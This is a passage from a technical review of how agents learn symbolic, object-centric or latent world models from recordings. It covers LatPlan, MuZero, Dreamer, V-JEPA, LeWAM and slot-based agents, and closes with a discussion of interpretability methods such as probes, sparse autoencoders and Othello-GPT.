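where q is the probability that the bit is true and ε is a target chosen by the designer. With the usual ε = 0.5, the penalty is zero at q = 0.5, so an unused bit tends to settle there. A little noise in the image can then flip it. The decoder learns to ignore such bits, so the reconstructed images still look right.

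A planner, however, treats two vectors that differ only in one unused bit as different states. It may search the same arrangement many times under different codes, or fail to reach the goal because no action sets an unused bit to the required value.

After training, Asai and colleagues replace the random sampling of bits with a fixed threshold. They also lower ε to 0.1, so an unused bit settles near q = 0.1 and the threshold turns it into 0. The lower ε raised the number of correct plans from 248 to 256 out of 280. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where the number rose from 32 to 39, while on the photographic 15-puzzle the number fell from 36 to 32. In an earlier version with less accurate preconditions, the same change raised the Sokoban result from 1 to 14.

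### From known options to symbols

Options are high-level actions with their own policies and stopping rules. According to *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015), a set of options isn't enough for abstract planning, because the agent would still have to plan over the original, detailed states. Konidaris and colleagues work out which facts the agent needs in place of those states.

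Their answer, which they first published in 2014 in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, is that the agent needs symbols for where each option can start and where it can end. These symbols are both necessary and sufficient for planning with the options. A symbol here is a name for a set of states, together with a test of whether the current state belongs to it. If I(o) is the set of states in which option o can start and E(o) the set in which it can end, a plan that runs o₁ and then o₂ is certain to be executable when

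all possible starting states are in I(o₁), and E(o₁) ⊆ I(o₂).

For example, suppose the ball has two options, "go to the right edge" and "go to the left edge". The first can start in columns 1 to 9 and ends in column 10. The second can start in columns 2 to 10 and ends in column 1. The ball can go right and then left because the second option can start in column 10, but it can't go right twice because the first option can't start there. The planner needs only these four sets of starting and ending columns, even if the screen is a thousand columns wide.

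Konidaris and colleagues make the same point with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. If the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four facts are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key and whether it has opened the lock. The same four facts are enough in a small grid, in a large grid and for a real robot with cameras and motors.

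In a simulated playroom whose state consists of 33 numbers, a standard planner used such symbols to solve the task in a few milliseconds. A physical robot also learned symbols from three-dimensional scans, its position on a map and its joint angles. One of these symbols represents an open cupboard door, which the robot must detect before it can pick up a bottle inside. When outcomes are uncertain, probability distributions replace the sets of states, and the planner can calculate a plan's chance of success.

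The method requires an agent that already has the options and learns about them by running them, so video of someone else's behavior would not be enough. The simplest version also requires that an option's end state not depend on where it started. A single step to the right breaks this condition, because starting in column 4 leads to column 5, while starting in column 5 leads to column 6.

*Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) calls the condition somewhat restrictive and says that it often fails for options as given. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) considers this less of a problem, because an option can often be split into several that each satisfy the condition. We could split the step to the right into nine options, one for each starting column, but the planner would then need a separate symbol for every column, so the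 number of symbols depends on how the options are defined. A looser version of the condition lets an option set some variables and leave the others unchanged, which corresponds to the effects in a PDDL file.

*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) solves the reverse problem, learning skills from symbols that people provide. For example, its method can learn a skill that starts when HandEmpty(robot) is true and makes Grasped(robot, stick) true. A learner given only raw recordings starts with neither skills nor symbols.

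### Relations from graphs and robot trajectories

LatPlan's facts have no variables that can stand for different objects, so its rules don't carry over to a new object. Bonet and Geffner (2020) instead learn relational rules from the structure of the state graph. As Asai and colleagues describe the method, its input is a graph in which each state is only an identifier and each transition has an action name. The method turns the search for predicates and rules that fit this graph into a logic problem, which a solver then works on.

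Suppose a player can steer both the ball and the leaf. The graph then has 100 points in a ten-by-ten grid, and this shape alone suggests two separate positions, even though the points have no content. But the method requires action names and a way to tell when two observations show the same state, and video provides neither. Asai and colleagues list the method as unable to handle noise, unlike a later one by Rodriguez and colleagues (2021).

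*From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava) instead learns predicates and actions from recordings of robots solving simple tasks. The recordings don't name the actions or mark where each one starts and ends, but they include each object's type, position and orientation, so the method doesn't have to find objects in images.

It first looks at where objects are relative to each other. For a pair such as a gripper and a can, it searches for small regions of relative positions that many successful recordings pass through. The score of a region is roughly

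(share of recordings that pass through it) / (its share of the space).

A region that takes up 1 percent of the space scores 100 if all recordings pass through it, while a region that takes up half the space scores at most 2. Each high-scoring region becomes a relation between the two types of object, and the relation is true of a pair when their relative position and orientation fall inside the region. The method also adds relations for whether a pair is in none of its regions and whether a region has room for another object.

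Each recording becomes a sequence of true and false relations. Transitions that change the same relations in the same way form one action, and those changes are its effects. Its preconditions are the relations that were true before every occurrence of the action, except some that look irrelevant because they never change. This rule is cautious, since it can keep an unnecessary precondition that happened to hold in every recording.

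To carry out a plan, the system samples positions from the regions and uses a motion planner to find paths between them. Shah and colleagues trained the system on tasks with one to three objects, such as placing planks or setting a table. They report that it could plan tasks with more than ten times as many objects without further training. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) also learns relational symbols from raw demonstrations, but uses them to learn neural skills that carry out the plans.

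### State machines, bit vectors and programs

Some methods make only part of the world model symbolic. *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf et al., 2025) proposes SWMPO, which learns a finite state machine, a model that is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state stands for a region with its own rules, such as water or land. SWMPO learns from low-level measurements rather than images, without labels for the regions. In simulated environments, the learned machines were used to build world models for reinforcement learning. A state such as "in water" identifies which rules apply but doesn't describe the full situation, so it can't replace the facts in a PDDL file.

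*Discrete World Models via Regularization* (Bizzaro and Serafini, 2026) presents DWMR, a model that turns images into bits and predicts the next bits. It receives the recorded actions but no rewards. Because it has no decoder, the encoder could give every image the same code. To prevent this, training penalizes bits that rarely vary and pairs or groups of three bits that depend on each other. The penalty on groups of three detects dependencies that pairs miss. For example, a bit that is true exactly when two independent random bits differ is unrelated to either one alone, but the two together determine it.

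As with continuous factors, independence alone doesn't determine which bits to use, so DWMR also favors encodings in which only a few bits change at each step, for example one to six.

Bizzaro and Serafini tested the model on a sliding puzzle in which the handwriting changes at every step, and on a game where the player slides across ice until something stops them. They report that its bits and predictions were more accurate than those of models that reconstruct the image. Adding a decoder improved the model further, so its advantage probably comes from the new penalties and training procedure rather than from leaving out reconstruction. The model's states are symbolic, but its predictor is an ordinary neural network, so it has no readable rules.

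A world model can also be a program. On the small screen, one line describes all of the ball's moves, including those against the edges:

ball = min(max(ball + a, 1), 10)

Such a program can do arithmetic, which basic STRIPS rules can't. A learner could search for a short program that reproduces the recorded transitions. But to find this line, it would first need the ball's column and the player's action, which unlabeled video doesn't provide. If the recordings never showed the ball at an edge, they would also fit a program that doesn't limit the ball's position.

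| Method | Given | Not given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatPlan | Image pairs | Facts, actions, rules | Rules that solve several image puzzles |
| Skills to symbols | Options the agent can run | Facts | Symbols sufficient for planning with those options |
| Bonet and Geffner's method | State identifiers and action names | Contents of the states | Relational rules that fit the graph |
| Shah and colleagues' method | Object types and positions | Relations, actions, boundaries | Plans for tasks with many more objects |
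| SWMPO | Non-visual measurements | Region labels | A state machine for reinforcement learning |
| DWMR | Images and actions | Facts, rewards | Accurate bit-level predictions |

### Are symbolic models easier to interpret?

LatPlan's rules have a clear format but are hard to read. A typical rule has conditions such as z36 being true and z16 being false, and effects such as making z60 true and z87 false. The autoencoder determines what each bit means, and that may not be anything a person would name. The rules are also long. In the 8-puzzle, the average action has about 59 preconditions and 59 effects, although a move changes only about seven bits. A hand-written rule for moving a tile needs two preconditions and four effects.

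Shah and colleagues' rules are much easier to read because they refer to known objects, such as a gripper and a can. A person can plot a region and see what it represents. The researchers, not the method, chose the name "Holding" after looking at the region. The name suggests a grip, but the relation is defined only by the gripper's position and orientation relative to the can, so it could be true of a gripper that surrounds the can without closing on it.

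Symbols can be useful to a planner even if nobody knows what they mean. With LatPlan's learned rules, one standard planning method needed about a tenth of the search time of an uninformed search. But a person using the system may still need to know what the symbols mean. LatPlan's users have to supply an image of the complete goal and can't ask only for tiles 1 and 2 to be in the right places. To write that partial goal as facts, someone would have to know which bits describe those two tiles.

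## What does model-based reinforcement learning show?

LatPlan planned with bits that nobody could interpret, and the latents used by the best-known agents in model-based reinforcement learning are no easier to interpret. These agents represent a situation as one block of numbers, without separate objects, and usually choose one action at a time. They perform very well, so they are a baseline for the methods described so far. For control, unlabeled data and explicit objects are useful if they produce better agents, or equally good ones with less practice or fewer labels.

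An agent can use a learned model to search and compare possible futures before each move, or to generate simulated experience to train on, as in Sutton's Dyna.

### Planning by search

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known agent that searches a learned model. As Vakhitov and colleagues describe it, it learns three functions:

x = h(observations so far), (r̂, x′) = g(x, a) and (π, v̂) = f(x).

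The first component turns the observations into a latent state x. The second predicts the reward and the next latent state for an action a. The third outputs a policy π and a value v̂, which estimates the total future reward.

To choose a move, the agent runs a tree search in the latent space. Each simulation follows promising actions from the present state until it reaches a state that the search hasn't visited. There, f estimates the value, and the search uses this estimate to update the scores of the actions that led there. The agent then counts how often the search tried each first action, N(a), and computes an improved policy:

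p(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T).

The temperature T controls how much the agent explores. Suppose the agent runs 50 simulations on the ball-and-leaf screen and tries "right" in 35, "stay" in 10 and "left" in 5. With T = 1, it then chooses these actions with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. With T = 0.5, the probabilities are about 91, 7 and 2 percent.

Training adjusts all three functions so that f's policy matches the search result, the predicted rewards match the real ones, and the value matches

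r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv,

where r₁ to rₙ are the next n rewards, v is the estimated value after them, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. None of these targets is a frame, so the latents don't have to describe the scene.

Suppose the agent gets a reward whenever the ball touches either edge of a ten-column screen. The latents can then leave out the leaf and the ball's color. Columns 4 and 7 are both three steps from the nearest edge, so they have the same value. But the best move is left in column 4 and right in column 7, so the latents must still distinguish them.

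Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. An agent can therefore play these games extremely well even if its latents were not trained to describe the board.

Some successors to MuZero add a more direct training signal. EfficientZero V2 also trains the predicted latent state to resemble the encoder's latent state for the actual next frame, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026). This is a form of joint-embedding prediction, and it lets the model learn from every step even when rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

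### How accurate is MuZero's model?

*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model can also predict the value of policies the agent doesn't follow. The model was less accurate for policies that were less like those that had collected the training data, which limited how much planning could further improve the agent. During normal play, the learned policy reduces this problem by directing the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

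For example, an agent that has learned to take the ball to the right edge will have few recent recordings of the ball moving left. Its predictions for five steps to the left may be poor, but this hardly matters while the search seldom tries that sequence. If the reward moved to the left edge, the agent would need those predictions, and its reward and value estimates would also be wrong. MuZero's results therefore show that explicit structure isn't necessary for mastering a fixed task with plenty of practice, but they provide much less evidence about transfer to a new task.

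### Practice in imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues since 2019, train their behavior on predictions from the world model. Starting from a recorded situation, the model generates an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states and rewards, without interacting with the environment. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to more reward in these rollouts.

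Dreamer's latents have to predict more than MuZero's. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Dreamer series trains its world models by reconstructing observations, and the latents must also predict rewards and whether the episode continues. On the small screen, they would have to encode the leaf even if it never affected the score.

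DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings. Performance fell much more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction error from shaping the latents than when they stopped the reward and value errors from doing so. This suggests that an agent can learn much of what it needs from frames without rewards. However, DreamerV3 had a record of every action because it made the recordings itself.

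### Does unlabeled data help?

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. In one experiment, they tested how many action labels its world model needs by withholding the mouse and keyboard actions for most of the video. Where an action is missing, the model receives a learned placeholder, so the same network learns to predict the next frame with or without the action.

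With action labels for 100 hours of video, about 4 percent of the total, the model reached 85 percent of the PSNR performance of a model trained with labels for all the video. It matched that model on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. With only 10 hours of labels, it reached 53 percent on PSNR and 75 percent on SSIM. A model with action labels only from the game's ordinary landscape also followed actions fairly well in the game's two other worlds, which look quite different.

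The researchers also trained an agent in imagined rollouts, without practice in the real game. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 actions, and they describe Dreamer 4 as the first agent to find one after learning from recordings alone. But this agent learned from recordings with action labels and from rewards based on game events. The experiment with few labels measured the quality of predicted video, so it doesn't show that an agent could find diamonds if only 4 percent of the data had action labels.

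V-JEPA 2-AC uses unlabeled video only to learn visual features. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by having it predict the features of hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements. The planner replaces the reward with the distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image.

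V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. It picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent, compared with 15 and 10 percent for Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation. For these tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC also received images of intermediate goals, which divided each task into shorter stages. It learned what the robot's actions do entirely from the 62 labeled hours. It learned useful features from the video, and these may have reduced the number of labels it needed.

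*Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (Alles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses latent actions to learn the dynamics from both labeled and unlabeled data. If a transition has a recorded action, the model infers a latent action u from the state and that action. Otherwise, it infers u from the state and the next observation, as an inverse dynamics model does. The rest of the model is the same in both cases, including a network that decodes u into a real action. Training also pulls both kinds of latent action toward the same predicted distribution, so that both use the same encoding.

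The agent then learns by offline reinforcement learning, using only recordings, without trying anything out. An offline agent tends to choose unfamiliar actions whose value it overestimates, and it can't discover the mistake. The researchers reduce this risk by keeping the agent's latent actions close to those that are likely in the recordings according to the model.

They tested the method on three simulated bodies, with action labels for 5 percent of the data and rewards for all of it. The table shows average scores across the three bodies for each type of recording. C-LAP is an earlier method that trains its policy in the same way but needs action labels. The third method predicts the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model and then uses TD3+BC, which has no world model.

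| Recordings | C-LAP, all labels | C-LAP, 5% labels | Guessed actions, 5% labels | Latent actions, 5% labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70.9 | 56.9 | 77.7 | 61.2 |
| Medium skill | 62.8 | 58.9 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Mixed, from training | 69.8 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 63.7 |
| Exploratory | 49.7 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 54.2 |
| Average | 63.3 | 45.9 | 43.8 | 62.4 |

On average, latent actions recovered nearly all of the performance lost by removing 95 percent of the labels. They helped most with exploratory recordings, where the score more than doubled. On expert recordings, they helped only a little and did worse than guessed actions. TD3+BC includes an imitation term that suits expert data, so the last two methods differ in more than how they handle missing labels. Some scores also varied a lot between runs. On the cheetah's expert recordings, the latent-action model scored 52.4 with a standard deviation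 of 23.5.

This is the most direct evidence that transitions without action labels can improve an agent trained by reward. But the inputs were full measurements of each body's state, not video, so they contained no moving background that the latent actions could have encoded instead of the agent's movements. Ordinary video also lacks rewards, so a system trained on it would have to get them some other way.

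*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real video, though its system learns by imitation rather than reward. The system has a frozen encoder from the V-JEPA 2 family, a predictor of future features, and a network that generates actions using the predictor's internal states. The researchers first trained the predictor and the action network on demonstrations of the test tasks. They then repeated this with a predictor pretrained on DROID robot videos, with written instructions but no action labels.

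This pretraining raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered test conditions, from 79.25 to 91.50 percent. Training for longer on the task demonstrations alone raised it only to 81.64 percent, so the gain came from the content of the extra videos and not simply from more training. On two real tasks for a two-armed robot, the average success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent. The unlabeled videos that helped so much showed robots, as in Garrido and colleagues' tests.

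### LeWorldModel and LeWAM

Two models from 2026, LeWorldModel (March) and LeWAM (October), learn from recordings that have an action label for every step but no rewards. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) describes both. They learn their encoders from scratch and keep the frames' vectors apart with a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the vectors for a batch of frames onto random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a standard normal distribution. If the vectors were identical, they would all project to one point along each direction, and the penalty would be high.

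LeWAM also learns to generate actions. Training mixes a recorded sequence of actions A with random noise ε,

A_s = (1 − s)ε + sA,

and the network learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To generate new actions, it starts from pure noise and follows the directions it has learned. If some recordings show an agent going through a left door and others through a right door, this process can produce either route. A network trained with squared error would produce the average, which leads into the wall between them. The full training error is

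L = feature prediction error + action error + λ · SIGReg,

so the encoder has to support both kinds of prediction.

To reach a goal image, LeWAM generates several plans with its policy and uses its world model to predict where each one leads. It then adjusts the plans by gradient descent to bring each plan's predicted final latent closer to the latent of the goal image. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best plan and plans again. *LeWorldModel* has no policy and starts its search from random actions.

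Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5 percent of attempts, compared with 50.9 percent for *LeWorldModel*. The difference was largest in tasks where objects touch, such as the Transport task, where LeWAM succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts and *LeWorldModel* in 2.8 percent. LeWAM also produced about 32 times as many plans per second on four of the tasks.

These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show that LeWAM's world model is much better. On four tasks, LeWAM's policy succeeded 86.7 percent of the time without any planning. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and had LeWAM search from random actions, as *LeWorldModel* does, it did about as well as *LeWorldModel* on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, and better on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the policy, which learned from the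 action labels what people or programs usually do in each situation.

On a real robot, Fu and colleagues used only the policy. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

The action labels also improved the latents. Without SIGReg, *LeWorldModel*'s latents collapsed on Push-T, and linear probes recovered no information about the objects, the agent or the action. LeWAM's latents still contained most of this information without SIGReg, because the model could not have predicted the recorded actions well from identical vectors. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an analysis of joint-embedding models likewise found that planning depends on combining action inputs with prediction in feature space.

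*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents a separate model also called LeWAM. It reports that the model's latents leave out visual features that don't affect the task, which on our screen would mean ignoring the leaf. The paper names real-world data, where such features are common, as a next step.

### Do explicit objects help?

The case for representing objects separately is strongest when an agent has to notice something small or compare several things. OC-STORM (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) extends STORM, a Dreamer-like agent, with extra features for the objects that matter in a game. People mark these objects in a few frames, and a pretrained segmentation network finds them in the rest. The researchers report better overall results than STORM on Atari and on Hollow Knight, a game with detailed scenery. By marking objects, people also give the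 agent information about what is important, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representing objects separately.

SOLD learns its slots without masks. Mosbach and colleagues (2025) report that it outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents without slots, on simulated robot tasks that often require comparing objects. Such tasks favor slots, and Nishimoto and Matsubara point out that SOLD also benefits from pretraining.

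Nishimoto and Matsubara's own agent, STICA, learns its slots from scratch while it practices. They tested it on eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot sees through its own camera. In the four Goal tasks, the robot must reach a marked area among fixed obstacles. In the four Button tasks, it must press the right one of several buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The table shows average scores for each kind of task. TWM, an agent without slots, uses a similar type of network for its world model.

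| Agent | Goal tasks | Button tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

STICA's lead over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the Button tasks. This fits the idea that slots help when an agent has to choose among similar objects and track moving ones. On a separate benchmark, STICA pushed an object to its goal in 33 percent of attempts, and DreamerV3 did in 16 percent. When the agent only had to move to an object, the two were much closer, at 74 and 68 percent.

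However, when Nishimoto and Matsubara removed STICA's parts one at a time on two of the Button tasks, a version with slots in the world model but an ordinary policy did only slightly better than TWM. Performance rose noticeably when the policy and value networks could also process the slots separately. It rose further when these networks learned a relevance score for each slot and gave less attention to irrelevant ones. An agent may therefore need a policy designed for slots before it gains much from them.

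### Slots in tree search

Two agents from 2026 combine slots with MuZero-style search. The first is COMET, from Vakhitov and colleagues' paper on causal object-centric models. It has a frozen slot encoder and a relevance score for each slot, as in STICA. To predict the next state, it attaches the action to each slot separately, so the network can learn how the action "right" affects the ball and how it affects the leaf. Versions that compressed all the slots into one action vector performed poorly.

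Vakhitov and colleagues compared COMET with UniZero, a similar agent without slots, and with several agents that use slots. Across eight tasks, COMET had the highest average score early in training. It learned faster and reached higher final scores on two tasks that require comparing simple shapes. It scored about the same as the others in a shooting game and an object-pushing task. In two simulated robot tasks, COMET's encoder sometimes put a cube and the background in the same slot, and another slot-based agent did better.

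The second agent, ObjectZero, adds slots to EfficientZero V2. On a task in which a robot finger must touch one object and avoid the others, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov found that ObjectZero learned about as fast as EfficientZero V2 and faster than the remaining agents, including DreamerV3. On a block-lifting task, ObjectZero was again almost level with EfficientZero V2. It had no clear advantage over EfficientZero V2, even though its slot encoder had already been trained on images of each environment.

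### Where objects fail

Predicting objects well doesn't guarantee good control. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built DLPWM, a world model that represents a scene as a set of particles. Each particle has separate latents for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. The model learned these latents without object labels, but it was also given recorded actions and rewards.

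Researchers compared DLPWM with DreamerV3 on lifting a cube and on predicting video with new combinations of shape and color. Over 15 steps, the two models' predictions were about equally close to the real video by LPIPS, including for combinations absent from the training data. But policies trained with DLPWM did worse on the cube task than those trained with DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

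Ferraro and colleagues examined the latents around 39 moments of contact. The cube's position, size and appearance latents began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it, while the cube itself was still unchanged. On our screen, the ball's recorded column would similarly shift whenever the leaf came near. The researchers suspect that these errors make the policy unstable, but they didn't test this by correcting the latents. They used only two training runs per agent, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

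The failure is informative because it occurred in object interactions, where representing objects explicitly should help most. An image error too small to notice in a predicted video can still make a gripper miss.

### Are object-based models more robust?

Explicit objects might also help an agent cope with changes in its surroundings. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this with planners that try to reach a goal image. They compared their slot model with *LeWorldModel* and with DINO-WM, which predicts the features of image patches without grouping them into objects. All three models learned from recordings that included actions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as the color of a block or the camera angle.

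When objects changed color on Push-T, the slot model kept the highest success rate. DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately, while *LeWorldModel* did very badly. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, both the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal performance under all changes. *LeWorldModel* fell to nearly the success rate of random actions when the floor color or camera angle changed. Random actions succeed 48 percent of the time in this task, so even a poor planner can look fairly successful.

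Both robust models use frozen features from pretrained image networks, while *LeWorldModel* trains its own encoder. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are probably the main source of robustness. The slots may also help, but the slot model's features came from DINOv3, a newer network than the DINOv2 used by DINO-WM, which could explain part of its lead. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, because a differently shaped block also moves differently when pushed, and separate slots don't help a model predict that motion.

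Slot quality still mattered in familiar conditions. With the same planner and type of predictor, the success rate on Push-T was 84.7 percent with SlotContrast's slots and 74.7 percent with VideoSAUR's. An earlier method had reached 85.3 percent with VideoSAUR by giving the model the agent's exact position and training it to predict some slots from the others. These additions barely helped with SlotContrast, so they seem to have compensated for poor slots.

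But pretrained features weren't always better. In Fu and colleagues' tests under familiar conditions, LeWAM's policy succeeded 86.7 percent of the time with its own encoder and at most 79.0 percent with frozen DINOv2 features. An encoder trained for one task can keep details that a general one discards, but it may also depend on colors or camera angles that stay fixed during training. Fu and colleagues leave tests with unfamiliar objects and viewpoints to future work.

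### When is explicit structure worth having?

MuZero and DreamerV3 are strong evidence that explicit object representations are unnecessary for a fixed task with rewards and plenty of practice. Their latents may still contain information about objects in a form that the policy can use. If so, separate slots only rearrange that information. With slots, the encoder can also divide the scene wrongly, and comparing every pair of slots takes computation that grows with the square of their number.

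Slots seem more useful when practice is limited and the agent has to choose among similar objects, as in the Button tasks and COMET's shape comparisons. But representing objects with slots is easier in these tests than it would be in a kitchen or a street, because the scenes contain few objects and the designer sets the number of slots to suit them.

Pretraining makes it harder to judge gains in sample efficiency. COMET's encoders learned from 300,000 to a million images, and its agents practiced for 500,000 to 2 million steps, depending on the task. UniZero had no pretraining. If collecting those images counted as practice, COMET's early lead might shrink or disappear. A fair test would give agents with and without slots the same pretrained features, the same amount of data and networks of similar size. STICA avoids the problem by learning from scratch, and its tests suggest that the design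 of the policy matters more than the slots in the world model.

The case against high-level actions is weaker. DreamerV3 chose single actions in Minecraft, but it received a reward at each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so the designers had already divided the task into stages. V-JEPA 2-AC's intermediate goal images served a similar purpose. Without such help, LeWAM often fails to reach distant goals, even though its world model predicts five steps at a time. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal from 25 to 100 steps away on four tasks, LeWAM's average success rate was 46.2 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for *LeWorldModel*. They suggest adding a higher-level planner to divide long tasks into subgoals.

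## Why are the learned representations hard to interpret?

MuZero and LeWAM choose actions by scoring latents, which works even if no one knows what the latents represent. But a person who wants to check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out needs to know. "Interpretable" has several senses here, and a model can be interpretable in one but not another.

### Naming, reading and changing a latent

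It helps to separate three demands:

- **Naming:** a person can give the latent a name that fits in every situation, such as "the ball's column".
- **Readout:** a probe can recover a quantity of interest from the latents.
- **Control:** changing the latent changes the model's behavior in the way the name predicts.

Suppose a model of the ball-and-leaf screen stores the ball's column in two latents, p and q, but its forward model uses only q. The name "ball's column" fits p, and a probe can read the column from it. But if we change only p, from 4 to 7, the model still predicts that the ball will move on from column 4. So p meets the demands for naming and readout, but not for control.

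Another model might store the rotated coordinates from the earlier example, with u₁ for the gap between the objects and u₂ for their midpoint. A linear probe can recover the ball's position exactly, because b = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. But someone who noticed that u₁ tends to rise with b might mislabel u₁ as "the ball's position". Raising u₁ by 1 would move the ball 0.71 columns to the right, as expected, but would also move the leaf 0.71 columns to the left.

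In practice, latent actions can also control predicted video without having clear names. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) replaced the latent action in one first-person video with one from another video. In the three examples it shows, the predicted hands and objects moved differently while the scene stayed largely the same. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) reports that its latent actions work across different scenes and bodies, but that interpreting one still mostly means watching the video it came from.

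### Why training doesn't produce readable latents

Training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the latents are readable. As the rotated coordinates show, a model can predict equally well when every latent mixes several factors. The choice of latents can still matter when they are used for something else. *DSReg* (2026) used 64 transitions to fit a simple model in which each variable depends on only a few others. With the original latents, this model did worse than always guessing the average. After rotating the latents to line up with the physical variables, the same procedure produced a model usable for predicting five steps ahead. The method doesn't determine the order or signs of the latents, so a person would still have to work out which latent represents which variable.

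Information can also be spread over many numbers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. For example, two numbers can represent three rare events if each event has its own direction:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, ½√3) and v₃ = (−½, −½√3).

Suppose v₁ stands for the ball touching an edge, v₂ for the leaf touching an edge and v₃ for the two objects overlapping. If only one event happens at a time, the model can easily distinguish them. But the first number is 1 for the first event and −½ for each of the other two, so a person who looks only at that number will see it respond to all three. The scheme works only if the events are rare, because the three vectors add up to zero, so all three events together give the same result as no event.

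A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features. It approximates a network's activations h as

h ≈ Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ,

using a large set of learned vectors wⱼ but allowing only a few of the coefficients cⱼ to differ from zero. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies this method to GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. The vectors come without names, so people have to find out what each one represents.

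A code's meaning can also change with context, as when "left" and "right" swap between columns in the remainder code. Finally, a model's categories may differ from ours even when its latents are perfectly consistent.

### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a game in which two players place black and white disks on an 8-by-8 board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The model was never shown the board. The paper then trained 64 nonlinear probes, one for each square, to predict from the model's activations whether the square held a black disk, a white disk or none. These probes worked well, but linear ones did poorly. Changing the activations to represent a different board also changed the moves the model predicted.

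*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 follow-up in which Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes did work for classifying disks as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose m is +1 for the current player's disks and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disk is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't determine the color even when both numbers are available. Classifying disks by player instead of color also suits the model's task better, because the rules for legal moves are the same for both colors.

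Nanda and colleagues changed the model's predicted moves just by shifting its representation of a square toward "current player's disk". This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses the information.

A readable board doesn't always have this effect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and that a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But interventions indicated that the one-layer model didn't use this information to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did, so the board in the one-layer model was like latent p.

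Researchers still disagree about the probing evidence. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that probes can't measure how well the separate squares fit together into a meaningful board, and that some earlier findings may be artifacts of probing. It used a different method to test seven model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and concludes that the results are more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

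### What can a probe establish?

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds. Later layers may ignore the information, and the probe may detect something that tends to occur with the target instead of the target itself. For example, if the leaf always followed two columns behind the ball in the test videos, a probe for the ball could succeed by reading the leaf's position.

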